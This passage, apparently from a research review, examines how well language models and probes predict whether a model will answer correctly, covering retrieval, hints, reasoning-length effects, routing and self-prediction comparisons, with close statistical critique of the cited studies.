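*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025) gives an example of this second kind of text. The question asks who sings "Does He Love Me" with Reba (the country singer Reba McEntire). With a passage about the song, Gemma 2 9B correctly answered Linda Davis. With two passages about McEntire's album of duets, it named Ronnie Dunn and Trisha Yearwood. All three passages concern her duets, so a predictor that checked only for a matching subject would return a high P(IK) for each.

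### Hints for mathematics problems

The GSM8K experiment has more controls. Kadavath and colleagues added "Here is a hint:" after a problem, followed by all or part of a worked solution. In one problem, a school class needs 400 points for a trip, and the model must find how many more points the class has to earn. The problem gives one pupil's points. The hint calculates the points of the other three pupils, adds all four numbers to get 255, and subtracts this from 400 to get 145. The full hint therefore contains the answer, and the model only has to repeat it.

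The researchers cut hints off at fixed fractions of their length and found that P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of the hint. Accuracy should rise too, and a calibrated P(IK) would match it at each length. The hint for the class trip has six calculations. If the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, then without the hint it will solve the problem 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of the time. With the first three calculations done, this rises to 0.8³ ≈ 51%, and with the full hint it should be close to 100%.

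"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tested wrong hints, which were solutions from the 52-billion-parameter model that led to a wrong answer. P(IK) was lower with these than with correct hints, but they still partly fooled the predictor. Hints written for a different problem lowered P(IK) below its level without any hint.

The results with irrelevant hints show that worked arithmetic alone isn't enough to raise the score. They don't show that the predictor can judge whether reasoning is sound, because the score could depend on whether the names and numbers in the hint match those in the problem. Comparing correct and wrong hints is more informative, since both involve the same pupils and points. But if the correct hints were the dataset's own solutions, they also differed from the wrong ones in who wrote them. Using correct solutions written by the model would remove that difference.

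Wrong hints of this kind are also a hard test because they contain mistakes that this model is prone to make and may have trouble spotting. If the model follows a wrong hint to its conclusion, its chance of success is close to zero and P(IK) should fall sharply, but the hint might help if the model ignores the mistake and uses the correct steps before it. Kadavath and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy with any of the hints, so it isn't clear how far off the predictions were.

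Longer hints affected P(IK) more consistently for the predictor trained on trivia, LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python than for the one trained on trivia alone, especially when the hints were incomplete. The four-task predictor also transferred better to GSM8K without hints. The researchers compared correct, wrong and irrelevant hints only on the four-task predictor, so those results don't show how such hints would affect the one trained on trivia alone.

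The LAMBADA passages may have helped the four-task predictor respond to hints. The missing word often appears earlier in the passage, as in the story about Gloria, so this predictor had already seen examples in which the text supplied the answer. Its response to hints is therefore weaker evidence of spontaneous generalisation than the less consistent response of the trivia-trained version. The paper doesn't specify which version produced the Wikipedia results. If it was the four-task version, the same caution applies to them.

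### Stored knowledge and knowledge in the prompt

Kadavath and colleagues suggest that how a model stores long-term knowledge is related to how it uses information in its context. What the predictor learned from questions the model could answer from memory carried over to questions where the answer was in the prompt. Perhaps the model reaches a similar internal state whenever an answer is available, whether from training or from an article. A value head that had learned to detect this state would respond in both cases.

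Familiarity could produce the same result, since the transfer experiments suggested that P(IK) depends partly on how familiar the names in a question are. An article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame repeats the key words of the question, which might make an obscure subject look familiar even if the article didn't contain the answer. This would also explain why wrong hints partly misled the predictor while irrelevant hints did not.

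Giving the model an article on the right subject with the answer removed would separate these explanations. P(IK) should stay near its original level if the predictor detects an available answer, and rise if it detects familiarity. Even the first result would only weakly support the suggestion, because recall and reading could work quite differently inside the network and produce similar states only at the end.

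### Text that doesn't contain the answer

Many current systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. The documents often lack the answer, so it matters whether the model can tell when they do. According to *URAG* (2026), researchers still have no unified framework for assessing how retrieval changes a model's confidence.

In *Sufficient Context* (2024), every model tested made up answers in many cases where it should have declined because the supplied text was insufficient. But the models also correctly answered a large share of the questions with insufficient text, presumably with help from what they already knew. A good P(IK) should therefore depend on both the text and the model's own knowledge, rather than dropping to zero just because the text is insufficient.

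Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out five conditions for how a model's uncertainty should change when it receives a document, assuming the document is accurate. The table gives these conditions for the question "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?", whose answer is Old Trafford.

| Answer without document | Answer with document | Document | Uncertainty should |
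|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | supports the answer | fall |
| Wembley | Wembley | contradicts the answer | rise |
| Wembley | Old Trafford | supports the new answer | fall |
| Old Trafford | Wembley | contradicts the new answer | rise |
| either | unchanged | unrelated | stay about the same |

The tested methods measure uncertainty about an answer the model has given, for example from the probabilities of its tokens or how much the model's sampled answers vary. They satisfied two of the five conditions and violated the other three in most cases.

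The last condition also applies to P(IK), including its fall when the model was given irrelevant GSM8K hints. That fall was correct only if the hints distracted the model and caused more mistakes. Measuring the model's accuracy with and without the hints would show whether they did.

Relevant documents don't always make a model more confident. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) examines questions that three models answered correctly both with and without relevant documents. The documents significantly raised the average log-probability of the answer's tokens for all three models on TriviaQA and on StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. They significantly raised it for only one model on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and for none on Natural Questions, which come from real web searches.

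Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a predictor specifically for questions with documents. It is a small separate language model that takes a question and one passage as input and estimates how useful the passage will be to the main model. Its training target is

v = (a + e)/2,

where a is 1 if the main model answered correctly with that passage and 0 if it didn't, and e, between 0 and 1, measures how well the passage supports the answer. The training also includes a separate loss for predicting a. When the main model receives five passages, the highest of the five scores serves as the prediction for the question.

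Across three models and six question sets, this predictor's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.86. On questions about things that don't exist, it reached 0.80 to 0.82, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for P(True), even though P(True) has the advantage of using the model's answers. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suggest that a model without the relevant knowledge may give a confident wrong answer and then fail to identify it as wrong.

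The predictor is useful for choosing which questions to answer. Averaged over the test sets, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model got 68% right when it answered only the 80% of questions with the best scores, while the 27-billion-parameter model got 65% right when it answered every question.

These results show that a question and its passages contain enough information to predict fairly well whether a model will answer correctly. They don't show that the model has self-knowledge, because the prediction comes from an assessor that also reads the sources. The researchers trained a new assessor for each model and each set of questions, so the results also don't show that an assessor would transfer to unfamiliar tasks.

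### Deciding when to retrieve

P(IK) can also help decide whether to search for documents. Chen and colleagues tested this with their yes/no score averaged over layers. If the score for a TriviaQA question was above a chosen cut-off, the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3 answered from memory. Otherwise it received the web search results that come with the dataset. The researchers report that some cut-offs reduced the number of searches without lowering accuracy, while others reduced searches but also lowered accuracy. They show the results as a curve and don't list the exact accuracies.

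The best cut-off depends on how much the documents help. Let p be a calibrated P(IK) for the bare question. Suppose that with documents, the model answers correctly with probability r₁ if it already knew the answer and r₀ if it didn't. Its overall chance of success with documents is then r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)p. Answering from memory is better when p is larger than this, which means

p > r₀ / (1 − r₁ + r₀).

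If r₁ is 0.9 and r₀ is 0.7, the cut-off is 0.875. The model should search even when it is 80% likely to know the answer, because the documents raise its chance of success to 86%. If avoiding a search is worth losing five percentage points of accuracy, r₀ in the numerator becomes r₀ − 0.05 and the cut-off falls to about 0.81.

How well the score ranks questions also matters. On TriviaQA, Chen and colleagues' score had an AUROC of 0.647 for Phi-3, 0.687 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.719 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the effect such values would have for a model that knows half of the answers and runs a search for each question in the lower-scoring half. It uses the same r₁ and r₀ as above and assumes that the scores of known and unknown questions follow bell curves of equal width.

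| AUROC | Right from memory | Right with documents | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| 0.647 (as for Phi-3) | 61% | 78% | 69% |
| 0.719 (as for Qwen) | 66% | 77% | 71% |
| 0.864 (as for the 2022 predictor on TriviaQA) | 78% | 74% | 76% |
| 1 (perfect) | 100% | 70% | 85% |

Searching for every question would give 80% accuracy. With Phi-3's AUROC, halving the number of searches would lower accuracy by 11 percentage points, compared with 15 if the questions to search were chosen at random. Matching 80% with half as many searches would require an AUROC of about 0.95. Skipping searches without losing accuracy is easier if the documents often mislead the model, or if the score identifies a small group of very easy questions.

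Setting the cut-off also requires marked examples, because the larger models' scores were poorly calibrated. On TriviaQA, expected calibration error was 0.25 for Llama and 0.27 for Qwen, compared with 0.08 for Phi-3. On SimpleQA's difficult questions, AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.61, but a model that gets almost all of them wrong should nearly always search anyway.

Waiting for a draft answer gives a better signal but takes longer. Chen and colleagues' score, which doesn't use an answer, took 0.2 seconds per question for the Qwen model on TriviaQA, but they acknowledge that it lags behind methods that use one. Computing the probability of a complete answer took 2.5 seconds and had an AUROC of 0.769, and the best method they tested reached 0.781 in 12.4 seconds. The extra time matters less if a search is slow or expensive.

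After the search, a system could compute P(IK) with and without the documents and keep them only if they raise it, which would avoid some misleading passages. This would require a predictor that responds to whether a passage helps the model answer, and the 2022 experiments did not establish that P(IK) does so for trivia. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata used their trained predictor in a related way. When they chose the best five, three or one of ten passages by its scores, Gemma 2 9B answered more questions correctly than it did with the same number of passages taken in the search program's original order.

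## Predicting success on problems that need reasoning

A hint can raise P(IK) on a mathematics problem by supplying part of the solution. Without a hint, the model has to write the whole solution, and its success may depend on steps it hasn't taken when it finishes reading the question. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the problem 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% of the time. The most accurate P(IK) for this problem is therefore 0.54, but no predictor that reads only the question can identify which attempts will succeed.

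*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) gives some evidence that models don't work out long solutions in advance. Its experiments used activations to predict up to eight tokens ahead in a model's reasoning. The activations generally carried little information about later steps, except on tasks with a regular structure, such as parity (whether a count is odd or even). However, P(IK) doesn't require a plan, because a predictor can do well by recognizing the kinds of problems the model usually solves.

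### Probes on mathematics and code

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes to predict success on mathematics and programming problems. They took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and used validation problems to choose the layer and token position. Their models included several from the Qwen2.5 series and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that can reason at low, medium or high effort.

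Lugoloobi and colleagues defined success in three ways: a single answer at temperature 0 is right, the most common of five sampled answers is right, or at least one of five is right. These can differ a lot. If a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, at least one of five attempts will be right 92% of the time. The most common answer will be right about 71% of the time if the wrong answers all differ (breaking ties at random), but only 32% if they are all the same. They also trained probes to predict the success rate over many single attempts, which is the ground-truth P(IK).

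The table compares the AUROC of the probes with that of two baselines based only on the question's text. One uses the number of words, and the other uses word frequencies, with more weight on words that are rare in other questions.

| Model | Definition of success | Probe | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | single answer | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
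| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | majority of five | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | single answer | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | majority of five | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | single answer | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | majority of five | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| *Programming* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | any of five | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | any of five | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

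The probe usually did best, but question length better predicted whether Qwen2.5-1.5B's single answers were correct, and word frequencies were slightly better for the DeepSeek model's programs. On programming problems, much of what makes success likely is visible in the problem's text alone.

The mathematics figures are averages over three test sets of very different sizes: 5,000 problems from MATH (a collection of competition problems), 1,319 from GSM8K and 30 from the 2025 AIME, a difficult American contest. Each set counts equally, so a few AIME problems can change the average substantially. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's average score is higher for predicting single answers than for majority votes (0.84 against 0.76), but most of the difference comes from AIME, where the model's single answers were right on only two problems. On MATH, the two scores are almost identical (0.837 and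 0.838).

Probes trained on MATH also had some success on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.72 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though the DeepSeek model was an exception, at 0.515. Probes trained on trivia had been close to chance on GSM8K when models answered without showing their working.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) predicted whether worked solutions from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B would be right. They balanced each of their three sets of mathematics problems so that guessing would be right half the time. Before the first token of the solution, their probes (small neural networks) were right 60% to 76% of the time. BERT, an older language model that they trained to classify the prompt's text, was right 54% to 69% of the time. The probes led by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test problems per set, the smallest lead could be due to chance.

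### When the model reasons for longer

GPT-OSS-20B solved 86.6% of MATH problems at low reasoning effort and 92.0% at high effort, while the linear probe's AUROC, averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME, fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from the activations, but the results for individual benchmarks, all for majority votes, are less uniform. The table also includes problems from the AMC, an American school contest, but the average excludes them.

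| Test set | Problems | Accuracy: low, medium, high | Probe AUROC: low, medium, high | Failures at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6%, 91.4%, 92.0% | 0.848, 0.842, 0.855 | about 400 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0%, 93.3%, 94.4% | 0.767, 0.660, 0.680 | about 74 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0%, 83.3%, 93.3% | 0.731, 0.600, 0.375 | 2 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 60.3%, 77.8%, 83.7% | 0.793, 0.735, 0.691 | about 485 |

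On MATH, AUROC did not fall. About four-fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the model at high effort solved 28 problems and failed only two. This gives 56 pairs of a solved and a failed problem, and the probe ranked 21 of them correctly. Each failed problem accounts for half of the pairs, so this AUROC is almost meaningless.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried a non-linear probe, a neural network with one hidden layer. Its average AUROC at high effort was 0.76, and they suggest the signal was still present but in a form a weighted sum can't fully capture. This recovery also depends on the two AIME failures, since the network correctly ranked 48 of the 56 pairs that include them. On the larger sets it did worse than the linear probe (0.823 against 0.855 on MATH and 0.610 against 0.680 on GSM8K). It was much worse at predicting success rates on AMC problems at high effort,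 where its rank correlation with the measured rates was 0.11, against 0.40 for the linear probe. These results give little reason to think a non-linear probe solves the problem.

The AMC results are better evidence of a real decline. AUROC fell by 0.10, and with this many test problems the standard error of each value is only about 0.01.

### Human difficulty and the model's own success rate

The AMC problems come with difficulty scores estimated from the results of school students who sat the contest. Lugoloobi and colleagues used these scores to train one probe to predict how hard a problem is for students, and they trained another to predict how often the model solves it. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted order is exactly right.

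| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word frequencies | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

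The probes predicted human difficulty much better (0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). This may be partly because human difficulty is easier to detect from the text, since word frequencies alone reached at least 0.72. Noisy labels may also contribute for GPT-OSS, whose success rates came from only five attempts per problem, but they can't explain much of the gap for the Qwen models, which had 50.

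A probe for the model's success rate appears to measure more than how difficult problems are for humans. The correlation between its predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low effort to 0.45 at high effort, and it predicted the model's failures better than the human scores did at every level of effort. The probe could still be measuring what is difficult for language models in general. Testing that would require a comparison between models.

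The length of the model's reasoning more closely matched how hard people find a problem. GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, and more so at higher reasoning effort. A long solution is therefore an unreliable sign that the model will fail, because it may only mean that people would find the problem hard.

### Lost signal or less predictable failures

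A fall in AUROC could mean that the activations carry less information about success, or that the remaining failures are harder to predict from any information about the question. In an invented example, a model working at low effort has a 95% chance of solving each of 80 problems and a 20% chance of solving each of 20 harder ones. At high effort, its chance on the harder problems rises to 80%, which raises its expected accuracy on a single attempt from 80% to 92%. Yet the AUROC of a perfect P(IK), which gives the exact success rate for every problem, falls from 0.875 to 0.66. It falls without any loss of information, because half of the failures now come from the easier problems, where they are due to chance.

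The word-frequency baseline suggests that something like this happened on the AMC problems. Its correlation with the model's success rate fell from 0.42 to 0.25, though the problems' wording is the same at every level of effort. A change in the model's activations can't explain this drop, because the baseline doesn't use them. The probe's correlation stayed 0.15 to 0.19 higher than the baseline's. For majority votes, the baseline's AUROC fell from 0.692 to 0.625, about two-thirds as much as the probe's.

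Fewer failures also make a probe harder to train. The AMC training set has 640 problems. If the model was as accurate on these as on the test problems, the probe had about 250 failures to learn from at low effort but only about 100 at high effort. The MATH training set, with 6,000 problems, would still have about 480 failures at high effort, which may be why the MATH probe did not get worse. For GPT-OSS at medium effort, a probe trained on MATH predicted success on GSM8K better than one trained on GSM8K itself (0.725 against 0.629).

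A model's failures can be predictable even when its accuracy is high. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS at medium effort both solved 91.4% of the MATH problems, but the probe's AUROC was 0.739 for the DeepSeek model and 0.842 for GPT-OSS. How predictable the failures are may depend more on their cause than on how many there are.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, compared two small models on MATH. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens per attempt increased the share of harder problems that Ministral-3 3B solved from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4 E4B stayed at 10% to 12%. Bulut then predicted success from each problem's official difficulty level, topic and simple text features. The AUROC was 1.0 for Gemma, though on only 16 test problems, and about 0.7 for Ministral. Failures from a lack of ability may be easy to predict from the question, while failures from running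 out of tokens depend more on how each attempt happens to go.

Less predictable failures and a shortage of training examples explain these results better than a general loss of signal does, but the results don't rule out some loss on the AMC problems. To test for it, researchers could sample many answers to each problem at every level of effort, calculate the AUROC a perfect P(IK) would get, and check whether the probe's AUROC falls further below that as effort increases. Five answers per problem are too few, because a model with a 90% chance of solving a problem gets all five right 59% of the time. Researchers would also need to train the probes on the same number of failures at each level.

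### Choosing a model for each problem

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes for routing, which means choosing a model for each problem. They had five options: GPT-OSS at three levels of effort, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the DeepSeek model. For a problem x, the router picks the option i with the highest value of

p̂ᵢ(x) − λĉᵢ,

where p̂ᵢ(x) is the probe's predicted chance of success, ĉᵢ is the option's average cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has a predicted chance of 0.80 and a cost of 0.1, and an expensive one has 0.90 and 1.0. With λ at 0.2, their scores are 0.78 and 0.70, so the router picks the cheap model.

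The table gives accuracy and cost on MATH, with five answers per problem at commercial prices.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-OSS, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Always GPT-OSS, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| Random choice | 88.9% | $15.43 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.0% | $28.37 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Perfect knowledge of which options succeed | 95.7% | $6.37 |

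In a separate calculation that included the cost of having every model read the problem, the router reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56. The reported saving of up to 70% compared with high effort comes from this calculation. But always using medium effort saves just as much and loses only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Compared with medium effort, the router with λ at 0.2 costs 12% less and is 0.3 points more accurate. The probes help, but most of the 70% saving comes from avoiding high effort, which is very expensive and adds little accuracy.

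The benefit also depends on the test set. On AIME 2025, the router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort at about a third less cost, though on only 30 problems. Medium effort alone solved 83.3%, so choosing between options mattered more than on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B was both the most accurate single option and nearly the cheapest, leaving the router little to improve. The results cover a range of λ values on the test problems, and anyone using the method would have to choose λ on other data.

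On MATH, routing with perfect knowledge of how each attempt would turn out would do much better than the actual router, so better predictions could still save money. Predictions made before the model starts can't close the whole gap, because each attempt's outcome depends partly on chance.

### Judgments made part of the way through

A predictor could instead run after the model has written part of its solution. The prediction would then use that reasoning as well as the question, so it would no longer be P(IK) for the original question.

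Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B solve MATH problems and asked it at successive points in each solution whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the solution grew, the yes/no score J moved towards 1 for problems where the model's final judgment was "yes" and towards 0 where it was "no". AUROC also rose, but it measured how well J predicted that final judgment, not whether the solution was right. The same pattern would appear if J gradually moved towards 1 on problems the model got wrong. If the final judgment is whichever of "yes" and "no" is more probable, AUROC must reach 1 at the end, whatever the model's accuracy.

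In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) tested how well a predictor called Gnosis could predict whether a model's answers were correct. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters and uses a frozen model's final-layer activations and its attention patterns, which show how much each token draws on earlier ones. On complete solutions to contest mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.93 to 0.96 for three Qwen3 models and 0.85 for GPT-OSS-20B. They trained Gnosis only on complete solutions, but it was nearly as accurate when given just the first 40% of the text.

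These scores are much higher than those of probes that read only the question, but they may not measure how well the reasoning is going. The test combined contests of different difficulty, so Gnosis could raise its score by recognizing hard problems. A long solution may also contain a draft answer well before it ends, and the predictor is then partly checking an answer, as P(True) does.

Comparing several attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. Bulut writes the overall AUROC as

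AUROC = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between,

where λ is now the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same problem. P(IK) is the same for every attempt at a problem, so its AUROC_within is exactly 0.5. This isn't a fault in P(IK), which is meant to compare questions. A predictor that claims to follow the reasoning, however, should score above 0.5 within problems.

A measure of a model's certainty can have a high overall AUROC even if it is poor at telling correct from incorrect answers to the same question, because very few of the pairs that AUROC compares usually come from the same question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. One measure had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs and 0.583 on pairs from the same question, but its overall AUROC was 0.799.

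Probes on activations show a similar drop. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sampled 32 solutions to each question from four models. On three test sets, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72 across questions, but only 0.51 to 0.55 among solutions to the same question. Bulut closely reproduced a published method that predicts success from the first four tokens of a solution, and found an AUROC of 0.849 overall but 0.496 within problems.

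This may explain why giving a probe more of the solution often barely improves its accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B on olympiad problems, Afzal and colleagues' probe was right 76.4% of the time before the solution began and 75.9% with the whole solution. For Mistral 7B on algebra problems, the probe's accuracy rose from 64.7% to only 67.4% after 90% of the solution, then jumped to 80.2% with the last tenth, where the answer usually appears.

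The probes in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.787 after the first step of reasoning, 98% of their AUROC on the full text. The paper takes this as a sign that the model already has information about whether its reasoning will succeed, but a probe that detected only the problem's difficulty could give the same result.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a stronger signal within questions. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. It had to decide whether statements followed from a set of facts and rules. An earlier version of the test used everything up to the final-answer line, but 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. Kirin therefore used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded answers that had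 already reached a conclusion.

On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. On a second, harder set, combining those token probabilities with features such as the number of proof steps did about as well as the probe (0.681 against 0.683). Question difficulty could therefore explain much of the first result. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% confidence interval 64% to 83%).

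Much of this signal was also in the visible text, since a word-frequency classifier given the same 48 tokens was right on 75% of the pairs. The probe and the classifier may both have been detecting how early an answer reached its conclusion, because the wrong answer in a pair usually did so sooner. On GSM8K, the probe ranked only 53% of pairs correctly, which is consistent with chance.

On Kirin's second set, predictions also improved once the model had begun reasoning. Adding the activations at the end of the prompt to the question features and token probabilities raised AUROC from 0.681 to 0.709, and adding those over the first 48 tokens of reasoning raised it to 0.758.

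## Self-knowledge or question difficulty: tests with a second model

Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that a P(IK) predictor might only be learning which questions are hard for language models in general. That could explain most of the results so far, because each model predicted only whether its own answers would be correct, and models tend to fail on the same questions.

Testing this explanation requires a second model. Suppose models M and N are both trained on the same marked answers to predict whether M will answer correctly. If P(IK) reflects only difficulty, N should predict this as well as M does, provided it understands the questions equally well. If M does better, it may have information about its own success that N lacks. Several researchers call this advantage "privileged access", a term philosophers use for what people can know about their own minds that outside observers can't.

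M might also predict its own performance better than N does because M is better at judging questions in general. The comparison therefore has to run in both directions. If each model predicts its own performance better than the other model does, a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

### Two models with different training text

Kadavath and colleagues ran this test on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture. They pretrained one on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy of it mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web text. They fine-tuned each model to predict its own results on TriviaQA.

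A and B got many of the same questions right, so the researchers focused on the questions that only one of them answered correctly. In the test set, A alone was right on 650 questions and B alone on 826. The table gives each model's average P(IK) for each group.

| Group of questions | Predictor for A | Predictor for B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A was right (650) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B was right (826) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

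Each predictor gave a higher average to the group of questions its own model got right, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. If both measured the same difficulty, they would have given the higher average to the same group. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, since each would have a standard error of about 0.016 if the predictions within each group had a standard deviation of 0.3.

The differences are still small. With the same standard deviation and bell-shaped distributions, they correspond to AUROCs of about 0.55 for A and 0.56 for B, so neither predictor could reliably identify which of these questions its own model would get right.

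The result also doesn't require either model to have privileged access to its own knowledge, because each predictor learned from a different set of marks. If A tended to fail on questions about television and B on questions about chemistry, each predictor could learn this from its marks alone, and so could an outsider with the same marks.

### Swapping the starting models

The second experiment in 2022 addressed this by keeping the marks fixed and changing the model. Kadavath and colleagues trained four predictors, one for each combination of starting model and marks.

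| Starting model | AUROC, A's answers | AUROC, B's answers | Brier score, A's answers | Brier score, B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 | 0.149 | 0.158 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.150 | 0.144 |

Starting from B gave better predictions of B's success than starting from A did, but both starting points predicted A's success equally well. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern among only the questions on which the models differed. They describe the results as mixed but encouraging.

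Starting from the model itself raised AUROC by 0.013 on average across both sets of answers. Both models may have an advantage of this size on their own answers, with B also a better judge of questions by about the same amount. B's better judgment would then cancel A's advantage on A's answers and double the gap on B's. It is also possible that only B has an advantage, and four scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

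The training text may explain the asymmetry. If the letters follow the order in which the paper describes the models, B was trained on all of A's text plus the web text. B might then recognise most of the names that A does, while A would have no way to identify the names that appeared only in the web text. A predictor that relied on familiarity with names would produce this one-sided result. That familiarity would be specific to B's training, so it would reflect more than general question difficulty. However, another model trained on the same text as B might predict B's success just as well.

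### Predictors built from other models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the exchange with newer models and reached a more negative conclusion. Their main test set was MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each model wrote a full reply, and a judge model with access to the correct answers marked it. They trained LoRA adapters on about 10,000 of these marked questions and tested the predictors on about 3,500 others. Each prediction was the probability of "yes" when the predictor was asked whether a named model would respond correctly.

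Some of these predictors also saw the reply, which makes the task closer to P(True), while the version without replies corresponds to P(IK). Seeing the reply gives stronger models an advantage because they can check the answer. With replies visible, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's success much better than Llama3-70B itself did (AUROC 0.875 against 0.788).

| Predictor | Model whose success it predicts | Accuracy | AUROC |
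|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 82.8% | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 78.2% | 0.753 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that Qwen and Llama each predict the other's correctness about as well as their own. The prediction accuracies they emphasise are weak evidence for this. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so a predictor that always returned "yes" would be about as accurate as any of the four predictors.

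AUROC is more informative. Qwen predicted its own success better than Llama did, by 0.031, but Llama predicted its own success worse than Qwen did, by 0.006. The average advantage of self-prediction is about 0.013, nearly identical to the 2022 figure. As in 2022, only one of the two models predicted its own success better than the other model did.

The same calculation gives Qwen2.5-7B an advantage of 0.009 when paired with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 when paired with Qwen3-8B. All of these averages are positive, but with about 3,500 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B predicting its own success also varied between the two comparisons, from 0.730 in one to 0.719 in the other. The true advantage could be zero or about 0.01, but it is unlikely to be large.

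MMLU may also be a poor test of self-knowledge. A model that doesn't know an answer can still guess right one time in four, and replies to the mathematics questions often contain long reasoning. No one could know from the question alone whether the guess or the reasoning will succeed.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a single predictor on the records of eight models. Without replies as input, it was about two percentage points more accurate than predictors trained only on the record of the model being predicted. Other models' successes and failures therefore help predict a given model's, which is good evidence that much of what these predictors learn applies to many models.

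### How agreement can hide a private signal

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that ordinary test sets can hide any privileged access that exists. Suppose a target model and an outsider answer 100 questions. Both are right on 45, both are wrong on 35, and each alone is right on another ten. Suppose also that a probe on the outsider's activations perfectly predicts whether the outsider will succeed, but has no other information about the target. The probe still predicts the target's success with an AUROC of 0.80, because the two models succeed or fail together on 80 of the questions.

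If the outsider also represents question difficulty better than the target does, its probe could match or beat the target's. A comparison on all 100 questions would then show no self-prediction advantage, even if the target had information about itself that the outsider lacked.

Ashuach and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. The models answered questions from three factual datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K). For each target model, the researchers trained logistic-regression probes to predict its success from activations at the end of the question. One probe used the target model's own activations, and the others used those of another model.

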